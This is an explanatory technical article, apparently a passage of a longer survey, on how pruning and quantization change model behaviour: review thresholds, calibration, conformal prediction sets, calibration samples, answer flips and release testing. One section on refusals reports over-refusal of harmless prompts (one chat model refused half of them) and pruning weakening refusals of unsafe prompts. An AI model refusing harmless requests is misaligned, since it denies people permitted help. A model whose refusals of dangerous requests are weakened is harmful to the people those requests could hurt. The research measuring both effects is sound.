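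Kim also shows that, for small changes in confidence, the number of changed decisions grows in proportion to the change. If 2% of inputs fall in each 0.01 of confidence near the threshold, and pruning moves those inputs' scores by 0.01 on average, about 2% of decisions change. An image with scores of 0.90 and 0.05 will not change its label after such a small shift, but it may well cross a threshold of 0.90.

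### How many decisions changed

Kim set each threshold so that the parent would send about 10% of inputs to review, then applied it unchanged to the pruned networks. The main pruned networks were lottery tickets, whose surviving weights are reset to their starting values before retraining. Those values were random on CIFAR-10, while the other networks started from weights already trained on a large image collection. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, ViT is a vision transformer, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

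| Ticket and dataset | Prune ratio | Accuracy compared with parent | Labels changed | Review decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | +0.16 points | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80% | −0.14 points | 4.8% | 8.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, Imagenette | 50% | +0.45 points | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| ViT-Tiny, Imagenette | 50% | −0.28 points | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 102 kinds of flower | 50% | −0.27 points | – | 7.3% |
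| ConvNeXt-Tiny, aircraft models | 50% | −0.93 points | – | 7.9% |

(The study also covers CIFAR-100, but without counts of review decisions.)

The 8.5% figure is large compared with the 10% of images that the parent sends to review. If the 80% ticket also sends 10%, about 4.2% of images must move out of review and the same share must move in. A person would then no longer see roughly four in ten of the images that the parent sent for review.

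Label changes don't explain all of the changed review decisions. Even if every image with a new label also got a different decision, at least 3.7% of the CIFAR-10 images at 80% pruning kept their label and got a different decision. For ConvNeXt on Imagenette, the minimum is 7.2%, about three quarters of all the changed decisions, although that pruned network was more accurate than its parent. One possible reason is that label smoothing crowded the scores together near the threshold. This training method set the target confidence for the correct class at about 0.91 in this case, instead of 1.

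All these counts come from ordinary test images. Fog and noise would probably increase them, because fewer images get near-certain scores under those conditions, but the size of the increase is unknown.

### Is pruning to blame?

Two unpruned networks trained from different random starts would also disagree about what to review. Kim acknowledges having no separately trained network of the parent's design to compare with. The closest comparison in the study is a small unpruned network that changed 21.6% of the decisions, but it can't serve as a baseline because it has a different design and is only 88.1% accurate, more than six points below the parent.

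A second experiment on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 suggests that most of the changes come from retraining. All four pruned networks below have lost 80% of their weights and are within 0.16 points of the parent's accuracy.

| Pruned network | Training starts from | Labels changed | Review decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights removed in stages, then fine-tuned | Parent's final weights | 1.6% | 3.2% |
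| Smallest weights removed at once, then fine-tuned | Parent's final weights | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Lottery ticket | Parent's original random weights | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| RigL, which replaces weak connections during training | Random weights | 4.8% | 8.9% |

The two networks that kept the parent's trained weights changed fewer than half as many decisions as the other two. This suggests that missing weights were not the main cause, since all four networks would then have changed about the same number. The fine-tuning learning rate also mattered. Removing the smallest weights all at once changed 3.7% of decisions here, but 6.9% in the earlier comparison, which used a different rate.

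The networks that started from pretrained weights did not show this advantage. On Imagenette, removing the smallest weights and fine-tuning changed 11.7% of ConvNeXt's decisions and 11.0% of ViT's, more than the tickets changed. So an engineer can't assume that fine-tuning from the parent's weights will preserve the parent's review decisions.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Kim tested whether low confidence still identifies unfamiliar inputs by mixing the CIFAR-10 test images with images from three other datasets (house numbers, CIFAR-100 and STL-10). The score is again an AUC, here the chance that a random image from another dataset gets a lower confidence than a random CIFAR-10 image.

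The parent scored 0.861 and the 80% ticket 0.843. In 1,000 such pairs, the ticket would rank about 157 in the wrong order and the parent about 139. Removing the smallest weights in one step and then fine-tuning gave 0.860, and a network with randomly chosen connections scored 0.832. The mixture isn't an ideal test, because nine of STL-10's ten classes are also CIFAR-10 classes, so high confidence on a new photograph of a cat, for example, is not an error.

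The direction of the change varied between networks. On Imagenette, the ConvNeXt ticket was slightly worse than its parent (0.829 against 0.843) and the ViT ticket was better (0.861 against 0.833). A WideResNet-28-2 with 80% of its weights removed had the largest loss. At the threshold needed to catch 95% of the house numbers, it raised false alarms on an extra 17.9% of ordinary images. For the ResNet-18 tested in the same way, false alarms fell by 6.6 points.

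### Choosing the candidate that behaves most like the parent

If several pruned networks are equally accurate, an engineer could pick the one that behaves most like the parent. Kim's selection rule does this with a single distance *D*, which combines differences in calibration, detection of unfamiliar inputs, review decisions, internal activations and other measures. Each difference is first put on a common scale, and *D* is the square root of the average squared difference. Among candidates within 1.5 percentage points of the parent's accuracy on validation images, the rule picks the one with the smallest

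$$D + 0.2\left(\frac{\text{accuracy gap}}{1.5}\right)^2$$

In the main comparison at 80% pruning, the rule cut the average distance from 0.784 for the tickets to 0.701 for the chosen networks. The share of changed review decisions barely changed, at 8.54% compared with 8.47%. A combined distance can shrink because a candidate is closer on some measures, even if it is no closer on the one that matters to the operator. There were also only six candidates to choose from for each parent, all with a similar number of changed decisions. An operator who cares about review decisions should select for those directly.

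### Calibration on clean and corrupted images

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of its answers with a confidence of 0.90 are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\big|$$

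where *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number of predictions in group *m* and *n* is the total. If a group of foggy images has an average confidence of 0.90 but the network gets only 70% of them right, the gap for that group is 0.20.

Mitra and colleagues measured the calibration of their pruned VGG and ResNet classifiers. On clean CIFAR-10 images, removing individual weights lowered the calibration error at every prune ratio up to 70%. Networks with filters or channels removed were calibrated about as well as their parents, or better, up to ratios of 40–50%, and only slightly worse beyond that. On CIFAR-10-C, the pruned networks had calibration error similar to or lower than their parents' at all five corruption severities.

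Corruption harmed calibration far more than pruning did. At the highest severity, the calibration error was more than five times its clean value for both parent and pruned networks. A confidence threshold that lets through few mistakes on clean images could therefore let through many in heavy fog, whether or not the network has been pruned.

*DNN Pruning and Its Effects on Robustness* (Mantowksy, Mualla and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, reports less uniform results on clean CIFAR-100 images for a VGG16 compressed with three filter-pruning methods. With two of the methods, accuracy and calibration both worsened rapidly beyond 25% compression. The third, HRank, lowered the calibration error by 35% and accuracy by about two points at 50% compression. At 70% compression, it lowered the calibration error by 77%, while accuracy dropped further. The network had become both less accurate and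 less confident, which counts as an improvement on this measure.

A pruned network can be better calibrated than its parent and still send different inputs to review. In the three-image example, both networks have an average confidence of 0.913 and get two of the three labels right. If all three images fall in one group, the two networks have the same calibration error, but two of the three review decisions differ.

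### Can the engineer just reset the threshold?

Choosing a new threshold for the pruned network is often the right response. If retraining has raised every score but left the inputs in the same order of confidence, a new threshold restores every decision. Such a general rise is realistic, since extra training alone made Zhang's unpruned vision transformer more confident on average.

If pruning has changed the order of the confidence scores, however, no threshold can restore the old decisions. In the three-image example, the pruned network is more confident about the foggy dog (0.92) than about the ship (0.87), so any threshold that sends the dog to review also sends the ship. Kim reports only the total number of changes in both directions, so it's impossible to tell how many a new threshold would have reversed. A new threshold would help a lot if most of the changes were in the same direction,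 but very little if they were evenly split.

Kim replies that a new threshold changes the policy as well as the model, so staff may have to recheck the review workload, the accepted risk, the monitoring and any formal approvals. This is little work for a photo app but a lot for a hospital. The objection therefore shows that pruned networks can be used with a review threshold, but it doesn't refute Kim's narrower point that equal accuracy doesn't make a pruned network a drop-in replacement for its parent.

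### Prediction sets after compression

Conformal prediction is a more systematic way to reset a threshold. Instead of one label, the model returns a set of labels that should contain the correct one at a promised rate, such as 90%. A system could act when the set has one label and ask a person when it has several. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the finished model on labelled examples that played no part in training or pruning it. Score each example by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label.
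2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick a cutoff. With 1,024 examples and a target of 90%, it is the 923rd score.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026), in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, point out that the standard guarantee holds for any pruned model, however badly pruned, provided that the calibration examples are fresh and resemble the inputs in use. But bad pruning makes the sets larger. They removed half the weights of RoBERTa, a language model that they used to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, and did not retrain it. Recalibrating with a new cutoff kept coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct label, at 90%, but it could not restore the model's ability to tell the categories apart. The average set grew from 1.43 labels to 2.31, and accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.4%.

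Their own method also protects weights whose removal would change the conformal scores most. For a weight θ and a score *s*, it estimates that effect as

$$\theta^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta}\right)^2\right]$$

and blends it with the ordinary pruning score. This reduced RoBERTa's average set to 1.88 labels and raised accuracy to 94.6%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model, it cut the average from 10.1 labels to 8.6, which is still too many out of 14 to be much help to a reviewer. A simpler rule based on ordinary training gradients did nearly as well in a matched test (9.2 labels compared with 9.0), so much of the benefit doesn't depend on the conformal score.

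A compressed model's accuracy is a poor guide to the size of its prediction sets. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?*, tested 12 quantized and pruned language models on five tasks and found that compression often changes accuracy and uncertainty separately. Kim notes that they recalibrated every compressed model, so their results apply to teams that reset the cutoff after compression rather than keep the parent's.

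Keeping an old cutoff can leave coverage far below its target. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated eight small language models under one group of settings and ran them under another. The settings were the precision of the stored weights and the temperature, which makes a model's scores more or less extreme. On a multiple-choice test with a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched. When they differed, it averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%, although the questions and the trained models were the same. The effect varied widely, and some mismatches raised coverage.

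These experiments don't include pruning, but pruning also changes the scores, so it too voids the guarantee until someone recalibrates. Doula and Mühlhäuser also describe a cautious remedy: calibrate under every setting and always use the loosest cutoff. An engineer could do this for the parent and its pruned version, and the guarantee would hold whichever one was running, but the prediction sets would be larger.

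Recalibrating on clean images still doesn't cover foggy ones, because they don't resemble the calibration examples. The 90% target is also an average over all inputs. Shihab and colleagues warn that a system can meet it overall while failing a rare group, and heavy pruning often reduces accuracy most for rare groups.

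## Pruned language models outside the data they were tested on

Retraining a language model with billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so engineers usually prune it in a single pass and retrain it briefly or not at all. They decide which weights to delete by running a small sample of text through the model. The relevant shift is from that sample to another domain, language or task, such as from web pages to computer code. A model pruned using web pages can keep most of its ability to answer everyday questions but lose nearly all its ability to write code.

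### One pass over a small sample

One-pass methods treat each layer separately. If *W* holds the layer's weights and *X* the signals that reach it as the model reads the sample, the aim is to find a sparse set of weights *Ŵ* that minimises

$$\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert_2^2$$

The usual sample is 128 passages of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, as Williams and Aletras (2023) explain in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*. Researchers call it calibration data, but "ranking sample" is a clearer name because the sample is unrelated to the calibration of confidence scores.

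For Wanda, the rule that Zhang applied to a vision transformer, the score of a weight is

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where the second factor is the strength of the weight's input over the whole sample. Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged. Suppose a weight of 0.2 receives a signal that is strong in code and weak in prose. On a prose sample the signal's strength is 1, so the weight scores 0.2 and loses to a neighbour with a weight of 0.3 and a signal of 2. If the sample includes code, the strength might be 5, and the same weight scores 1.0 and survives.

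SparseGPT, the other common method, works through a layer column by column, deleting weights and also adjusting the remaining ones to make up for the resulting error on the sample. The sample therefore affects both which weights survive and their values.

Without retraining, language models tolerate much less pruning than the image classifiers in earlier sections. LLaMA-7B's average score on a set of mostly commonsense tests fell from 64.3% to between 52% and 54% after Wanda or SparseGPT deleted two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that graphics processors can exploit. Quantizing the model to 4 bits instead lowered the average by about one point or less.

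### What the sample leaves out

Williams and Aletras varied only the sample of text used for compression. They drew ten random samples from each of five sources of English text and used each sample to compress nine models with two pruning and two quantization methods, which gave 1,800 compressed models. Vicuna-7B pruned with SparseGPT averaged 56.3% when the sample was filtered web text and 52.7% when it was news articles. Wanda was less sensitive to the source on LLaMA-7B, where the best and worst sources were half a point apart. For SpQR, one of the quantization methods, the gap was usually about 0.2 points.

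Scores also varied by chance. Pruning LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT on ten different samples from the same web collection, C4, produced models that scored from 66.4% to 73.0% on a test of yes-or-no questions. A developer who tries only one sample can't tell whether the result is typical.

The sources in that study were mostly prose and the tests mostly commonsense, so the domain changed little. Xu, Xing and colleagues tested a larger change in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026). They pruned language models without retraining, using 15 single sources and several mixtures, and measured four kinds of ability. The table shows how much of its original score LLaMA-3.1-8B kept after SparseGPT deleted 60% of its weights.

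| Ranking sample | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| MetaMath (maths problems) | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Mixture with extra code | 58.1% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 21.8% |
| Equal mixture of all four | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

Accuracy on two commonsense tests varied by only 2.85 points across four samples, so a developer who tested only commonsense would hardly notice the effect of the choice of sample. But that choice determined whether the model could still write working programs. Replacing C4 with the equal mixture preserved about half of the coding score and lowered general ability by one point. The maths sample also preserved some coding ability although it contained no code, so a sample can partly protect a domain it doesn't cover.

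The choice of calibration sample mattered more with heavier pruning. Averaged over the four abilities, the equal mixture beat C4 by 4.6 points at a prune ratio of 30% and by 18.8 points at 60%. With Wanda at 60%, the results differed by at most 4.4 points, partly because no sample in the main comparison preserved more than 17% of the coding score. Xu and colleagues suggest that SparseGPT is more sensitive because it uses the sample twice, though they say the results don't prove this.

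On new benchmarks that weren't used to build the samples, the model pruned with the equal mixture kept 64.4% of its original score, while the model pruned with C4 kept 44.4%. This is good evidence that the mixture preserves more than performance on particular tests. But the new benchmarks still measured abilities that the mixture was built to cover, so they don't show how the model would perform on other material, such as legal contracts.

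Other pruning experiments found smaller trade-offs of the same kind. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) found that, for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, pruning with a sample of worked maths solutions preserved more mathematical ability than pruning with ordinary pre-training text, but the score on a science test was 2.2% lower. In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025), the choice of sample greatly affected how well pruned models judged whether a review was positive, but had little effect on how well they judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) had already found that C4 gives consistent results but is not the best choice.

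A change of language seems to do less harm than a change from prose to code, at least under moderate pruning. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They removed whole experts without retraining. With an English calibration sample, the model remained competitive in seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Russian, until they pruned heavily. Its performance then fell faster than with a sample in the language being tested.

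That comparison set English web text against exam questions in each language, so the kind of text changed along with the language. Oddly, the unpruned model scored 56.3% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects, while pruned versions scored 58.5% to 61.7%. Such a gain without retraining suggests that something in the test set-up lowered the original model's score, which makes it harder to tell how much pruning reduces performance.

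### Changes behind a steady score

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed that developers of compressed language models report flips and divergence as well as accuracy. They count a flip only when an answer changes from right to wrong or wrong to right, so their figures are lower than the churn defined earlier, which also includes changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those changes would raise the flip counts by 20–40% on multiple-choice tests.

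Most of their evidence comes from quantized models. Across six quantization methods and seven tests, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original model's, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They also pruned Llama-2-13B with Wanda and, separately, by dropping its last layers. With both methods, flips on MMLU rose steadily as more was removed, even while accuracy hardly changed.

The gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because a four-option question has three ways to become wrong and only one to become right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin, which tends to be narrower on questions the model gets wrong, so those answers change more easily. In a Llama-2-70B quantized to 4 bits, 5.0% of the right answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones did. If the original got 630 of 1,000 questions right, about 32 right answers would be lost and 49 wrong ones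 would change. If a third of those 49 switched to the right option by chance, 16 would become right, and accuracy would fall by 1.6 points while 4.8% of answers flipped. In practice more than a third switch to the right option, because the remaining options aren't equally plausible, and this brings the gains closer to the losses.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how common this is in public test records. All the compressed models were quantized, not pruned. Singh compared them with their originals in 1,707 combinations of model and test, for models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of items that flipped was 12.0%, 5.4 times as much. Accuracy was exactly equal in 145 comparisons, but some items still flipped in 128 of them.

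The 5.4 is a ratio of two medians. The typical ratio within a single comparison was lower, 3.85, excluding cases where accuracy didn't change. The records also cover only models people chose to submit, so they describe published evaluations better than quantization in general. Still, the ratio was almost the same for hobbyists' models from 2023 and for one company's recent releases, although the recent ones flipped only about a third as many items.

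Singh also varied the ranking sample for quantized models, compressing the same models with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on five different draws. Both methods used the same sample in each draw. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, changing the draw changed which method scored higher. Singh didn't test pruning, but Williams and Aletras found pruning more sensitive to the sample than quantization, so a small lead for one pruning method on a single sample is weak evidence that it is better.

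### From divergence to changed tokens

Counting flips requires questions with known answers. Divergence needs only text, because a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Let *p*<sub>t</sub> be the original's probabilities at position *t* of a text, and *q*<sub>t</sub> the compressed model's. Two common measures of the difference at that position are

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\big[\log p_t(v) - \log q_t(v)\big] \qquad\quad \mathrm{TV}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \big|\,q_t(v) - p_t(v)\,\big|$$

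where *v* runs over the vocabulary. KL is the divergence used in distillation, and TV is called total variation. If the original gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.4 and the compressed model gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the total variation at that position is 0.1. The figure for a whole text is the average over its positions.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, asked how many of a model's top choices change for a given divergence from the original. The study covers 802 altered copies of 19 models. Of these copies, 211 were pruned (by weight size, Wanda, SparseGPT or layer removal) and most of the rest were quantized. Each copy read the same text as its original, and a flip is any position where their most probable tokens differ.

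The share of flipped tokens is nearly equal to the total variation. The ratio of the first to the second had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so a total variation of 0.04 means that about 4% of the top choices change. The two don't have to be this close mathematically, but adding random noise to the original's outputs produces nearly the same ratio, which suggests that compression disturbs the outputs much as noise does.

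KL is harder to interpret. When the scores shift slightly, the number of flips grows in proportion to the shift, but KL grows with its square, so flips follow the square root of KL. However, researchers average KL over tokens before taking the root. Suppose every token of one text has a KL of 0.04, while in another text a quarter of the tokens have 0.16 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.04, but the average root is 0.2 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so the first should have about twice as many flips. Maths problems resemble the second text, since most tokens are near certain and the divergence is concentrated in a few. Across models and kinds of text, the factor that converts the root of KL into flips varied fourfold.

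To see whether these relations hold in a new domain, Felicio wrote down predictions and then tested eight of the models on Python code, which had not been used in the fitting. The ratio for total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight. Flips still followed roughly the square root of KL, but the conversion factor fell outside its predicted range in five models, and the curve that had fitted every compression method on the earlier texts failed in all eight.

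The failure matters for pruning in particular. On code, models pruned with SparseGPT flipped 21% more tokens than the KL curve predicted, and models pruned with Wanda flipped 12% more. A developer who relied on KL would therefore think these pruned models closer to their originals on code than they are. (Felicio hadn't planned this comparison in advance.)

A second test used three models from outside the study and their pruned and quantized copies. The ratio for total variation fell to 0.91 for one of the models on code. When Felicio used the conversion factor from one kind of text to predict flips on another in the same model, the predictions were off by a median of 10–16% with total variation and 34–53% with KL.

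Felicio's conversion from total variation to flips still applies to new data, but the total variation itself may change. A low value on web pages doesn't imply a low one on code, so a developer still has to run both models on the new text, and could then count the flips directly from the same outputs. The result is therefore more useful for reading other people's reports. It also covers only one step at a time, and when a model writes freely, a single changed token alters the text that all later tokens depend on.

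### Distance without direction

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter even when accuracy holds, because quantized versions of Llama-2-70B did worse in open-ended conversation. GPT-4 rated the original model's answers 7.4 out of ten and the quantized versions' answers 6.8 to 7.2. The smaller models did not decline consistently, and Dutta and colleagues describe flips only as a warning that behaviour has changed.

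Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, show why the warning has limits. They tested 28 quantized versions of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 41 of another, Devstral-Small-2-24B, on coding, maths and other tasks. None of the models was pruned. If *V* answers flip in a test of *N* questions, and a share *f* of the flips are repairs, then

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

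With 60 flips in 1,000 questions, the score falls by 1.2 points if 40% of the flips are repairs and rises by 1.2 points if 60% are. KL tracked *V* well but provided little information about *f*.

Across all versions, those with higher KL tended to have lower quality, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). Among versions close to the original, which a developer would normally choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. On coding problems that exactly one of two close versions solved, the version with the lower KL was the one that solved it only 42–49% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

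The correlation collapses among "close" versions partly because Nikolić and colleagues set the cutoff for "close" where the correlation stopped being detectable. Each group also contained only 16 or 17 versions, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The main point doesn't depend on this cutoff, because they repeated the analysis with one based on quality, and the formula holds wherever each answer is either right or wrong. KL can show that a model is badly damaged, but it is a poor way to choose among good ones.

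Pruned models with similar KL and similar shares of flipped tokens can differ widely in accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL on maths problems and nearly the same share of flipped tokens. The copy pruned by weight size lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the copy pruned with Wanda gained 4.8. One likely reason is that swapping a word for a synonym and swapping one digit for another each count as one flip, but only the digit change ruins a calculation.

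### Refusals after pruning

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but ordinary accuracy tests don't measure whether that behaviour survives pruning. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed 12.5% to 25% of the blocks (groups of layers) from four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The models refused 66% to 97% of 100 unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards.

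The pruned models lost more of their other abilities, keeping at most 7% of their scores in maths and in calling software tools correctly. The sample that guided the pruning contained equal numbers of examples of six kinds, including maths, tool use and safety, so covering an ability in the sample doesn't guarantee that it survives, at least when whole blocks are removed.

The fall in refusals doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more dangerous. Dhoka and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which matched a human reader's judgment on 92% of sampled responses. They didn't check whether the other answers were harmful. A model too damaged to do arithmetic may produce nonsense where it used to refuse. The risk is clearer once retraining has restored the model's other abilities.

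Retraining didn't always restore refusals. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and retraining on a mixture without safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. When the retraining used an equal mixture that included safety examples, the pruned model refused about half of the harmless prompts, as the original had. Averaging the two error rates can hide such a change, so Dhoka and colleagues recommend reporting both refusal rates.

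Pruning can also weaken refusals in larger models. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) pruned Llama-2-7B-Chat at a ratio of 30%. With an existing method, the model correctly refused or answered in 57.5% of cases, and it failed to refuse 35.3% of the prompts it should have refused. A method designed to protect the parts of the network involved in refusals raised the first figure to 74.1% and lowered the second to 21.6%.

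Pruning can also increase refusals. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) chose what to remove with the aim of improving safety, and the refusal rate on one test set rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The effect therefore depends on what the engineer removes, not just on the prune ratio. A higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement, because models can also refuse harmless prompts. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused half of the harmless prompts it was given.

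## Testing a pruned model before it replaces its parent

Before a pruned model replaces its parent, an engineer has to measure its accuracy, its changed answers and its review decisions under the conditions it will meet in use. A release test could have six steps:

1. List the shifts expected in use, such as fog, night or a new camera.
2. Keep some whole kinds of shift out of training, pruning and retraining.
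3. Set the largest acceptable loss for each shift before seeing any results.
4. Run the parent and the pruned model on the same inputs.
5. For each shift, report both accuracies, the harmful flips, the repairs and the changed review decisions.
6. After release, keep comparing the two models on a sample of real inputs.

### Whether to prune at all

Liebenwein and colleagues give four guidelines:

1. Don't prune if unexpected shifts may occur in use.
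2. Prune moderately if you know some of the shifts in advance.
3. Prune fully if you can account for all of them during training and pruning.
4. Add altered images during retraining, to raise the prune ratio the network can tolerate.

Taken literally, the first guideline rules out pruning for almost any outdoor camera, because nobody can exclude a cracked lens or unusual weather. But some pruned networks in earlier sections kept their accuracy on corruptions they never trained on, including the WRN16-8 with 90% of its weights removed, Kim's ResNet-18 ticket at a prune ratio of 50%, and the ResNet-18 that Diffenderfer's team pruned to 95% with learning-rate rewinding.

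The researchers chose the corruptions in advance, and a network that handles those 15 could still fail on another, so these results don't refute the guideline. But they show that how well a pruned network handles corrupted data depends on the network and the pruning method, which is a reason to test pruned networks rather than refuse to use them.

The guideline also depends on the engineer being able to keep using the parent. If the parent doesn't fit on the device, the alternative may be a small network trained from scratch, which can be much worse than the pruned one. In Kim's larger comparison, a small unpruned network scored 61.0% on corrupted images, about 10 points below the 80% ticket.

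The second guideline probably applies to most products, but it gives no number for "moderately". For a ResNet20 on noisy images, even light pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a point. The condition in the third guideline is impossible to verify because nobody can list every shift. The fourth is well supported for weight pruning, at least against corruption similar to what the engineer adds.

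### Holding out whole kinds of shift

Engineers normally test a network on images held out from training. Liebenwein and colleagues argue that they should also hold out a data distribution. If a network has trained on images with shot noise, a good score on new images with shot noise is weak evidence of how well it handles fog.

The engineer could retrain the pruned network on three of the four groups of standard corruptions and test it on the fourth, repeating this until each group has been left out once. But the network that ships will probably be trained on all four groups, so this tests the pruning procedure and not the finished network. The finished network needs to be tested on a shift that was not used for training or for choosing the prune ratio. If it fails and the engineer prunes less, the next test needs a new shift, because the old one has now influenced the choice of prune ratio.

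The test must also process both models' inputs and outputs in the same way. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a language model's output, and the model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. With images, different resizing or a different random draw of noise could similarly affect the comparison. The test should also run the pruned model on the device it is meant for. *Compress and Compare* (Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from earlier interviews with engineers in which an object detector's outputs began to jitter after quantization. The team noticed only when they ran it on the device for a demonstration.

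### What to report for each shift

Here is an invented report for a pruned network, with 25,000 images per condition and a tolerance of half a point. The last column gives the largest plausible loss, taken as the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

| Condition | Parent's accuracy | Pruned accuracy | Harmful flips | Repairs | Largest plausible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.0% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.21 points |
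| JPEG compression | 88.0% | 88.2% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.03 points |
| Fog | 80.0% | 79.8% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 0.53 points |
| Noise | 70.0% | 69.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 1.34 points |

The pruned network passes on clean and compressed images and fails on noisy ones. It lost only 0.2 points on foggy images, but there were too few of them to rule out a loss above the tolerance, so the engineer needs to test more before deciding.

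Each condition needs its own tolerance, because an average can easily hide a failure on one of them. The average loss over the three corruptions looks acceptable at 0.33 points, but averaging divides the loss on a failing condition by the number of conditions, and gains elsewhere cancel part of it. With 15 corruptions, a network could lose 7 points on one and nothing on the others, and the average loss would still be only 0.47 points.

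A release test should check both whether the service has become worse, using accuracy and the error rate among automatic decisions, and whether it has changed, using flips and review decisions. Kim treats these as separate questions.

The engineer should keep the parent's threshold for sending images to human review, then count how many images the pruned model moves into review and how many it moves out. Images that move into review only add work, but those that move out can include wrong answers that a person used to catch. A changed label matters less if both models send the image to review, since a person will look at it anyway.

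### How many images the test needs

Suppose the pruned network is truly as accurate as its parent, and the engineer wants to show that its loss is below a tolerance *m*. Each image adds 1 to the loss if it is a harmful flip, subtracts 1 if it is a repair, and otherwise adds nothing. When the two kinds of flip are equally common, the variance of these values is simply *p*, the share of images whose correctness changes. Singh uses this to work out the number of images:

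$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,p}{m^2} \approx \frac{6.18\,p}{m^2}$$

The 1.645 gives a network whose true loss equals the tolerance at most a 5% chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives a network with no loss an 80% chance. For a tolerance of half a percentage point, *m* is 0.005.

| Share of images whose correctness changes | Images needed for a half-point tolerance | Smallest tolerance that 10,000 images allow |
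|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9,900 | 0.50 points |
| 10% | 24,700 | 0.79 points |
| 20% | 49,400 | 1.11 points |

The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are just enough if pruning changes the model's answers on 4% of them, which is plausible for clean images. Corruption usually makes more answers change, so 10,000 images can be too few for fog or noise.

A test's difficulty affects how many questions are needed only by affecting how many answers change after compression. Singh calculates that a two-point tolerance requires 2,164 questions on MMLU but only 749 on GPQA, a harder science test, because compressed models change fewer answers on GPQA.

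Running both models on the same images saves a lot of data. An engineer who tested two 90% accurate networks on separate sets of images would have to replace *p* with 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and would need about 44,500 images in each set.

Several things push the numbers up:

- **A small real loss.** If the network truly loses 0.25 points, only half the tolerance is left, and the test needs about four times as many images.
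- **A test in both directions.** The factor of 6.18 is right for showing that the network isn't worse. To show that it is neither worse nor better by more than the tolerance, the factor is 8.56. Singh's tables use 6.18 for this two-sided test, which gives an equally accurate model only about a 60% chance of passing.
- **Many conditions.** If a harmless network has an 80% chance of passing each of 15 independent tests, it has only a 3.5% chance of passing all of them. Raising that to 80% takes a factor of about 14.6, or 58,400 images per condition when 10% of answers change.

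CIFAR-10-C contains 750,000 images, but these are 75 corrupted versions of each of 10,000 photographs. A network that fails on a photograph in light fog will probably fail on it in heavy fog, so the engineer should treat each photograph, rather than each corrupted copy, as one independent sample when calculating uncertainty. Similarly, thousands of video frames from one foggy drive may provide little more information than a few independent pictures.

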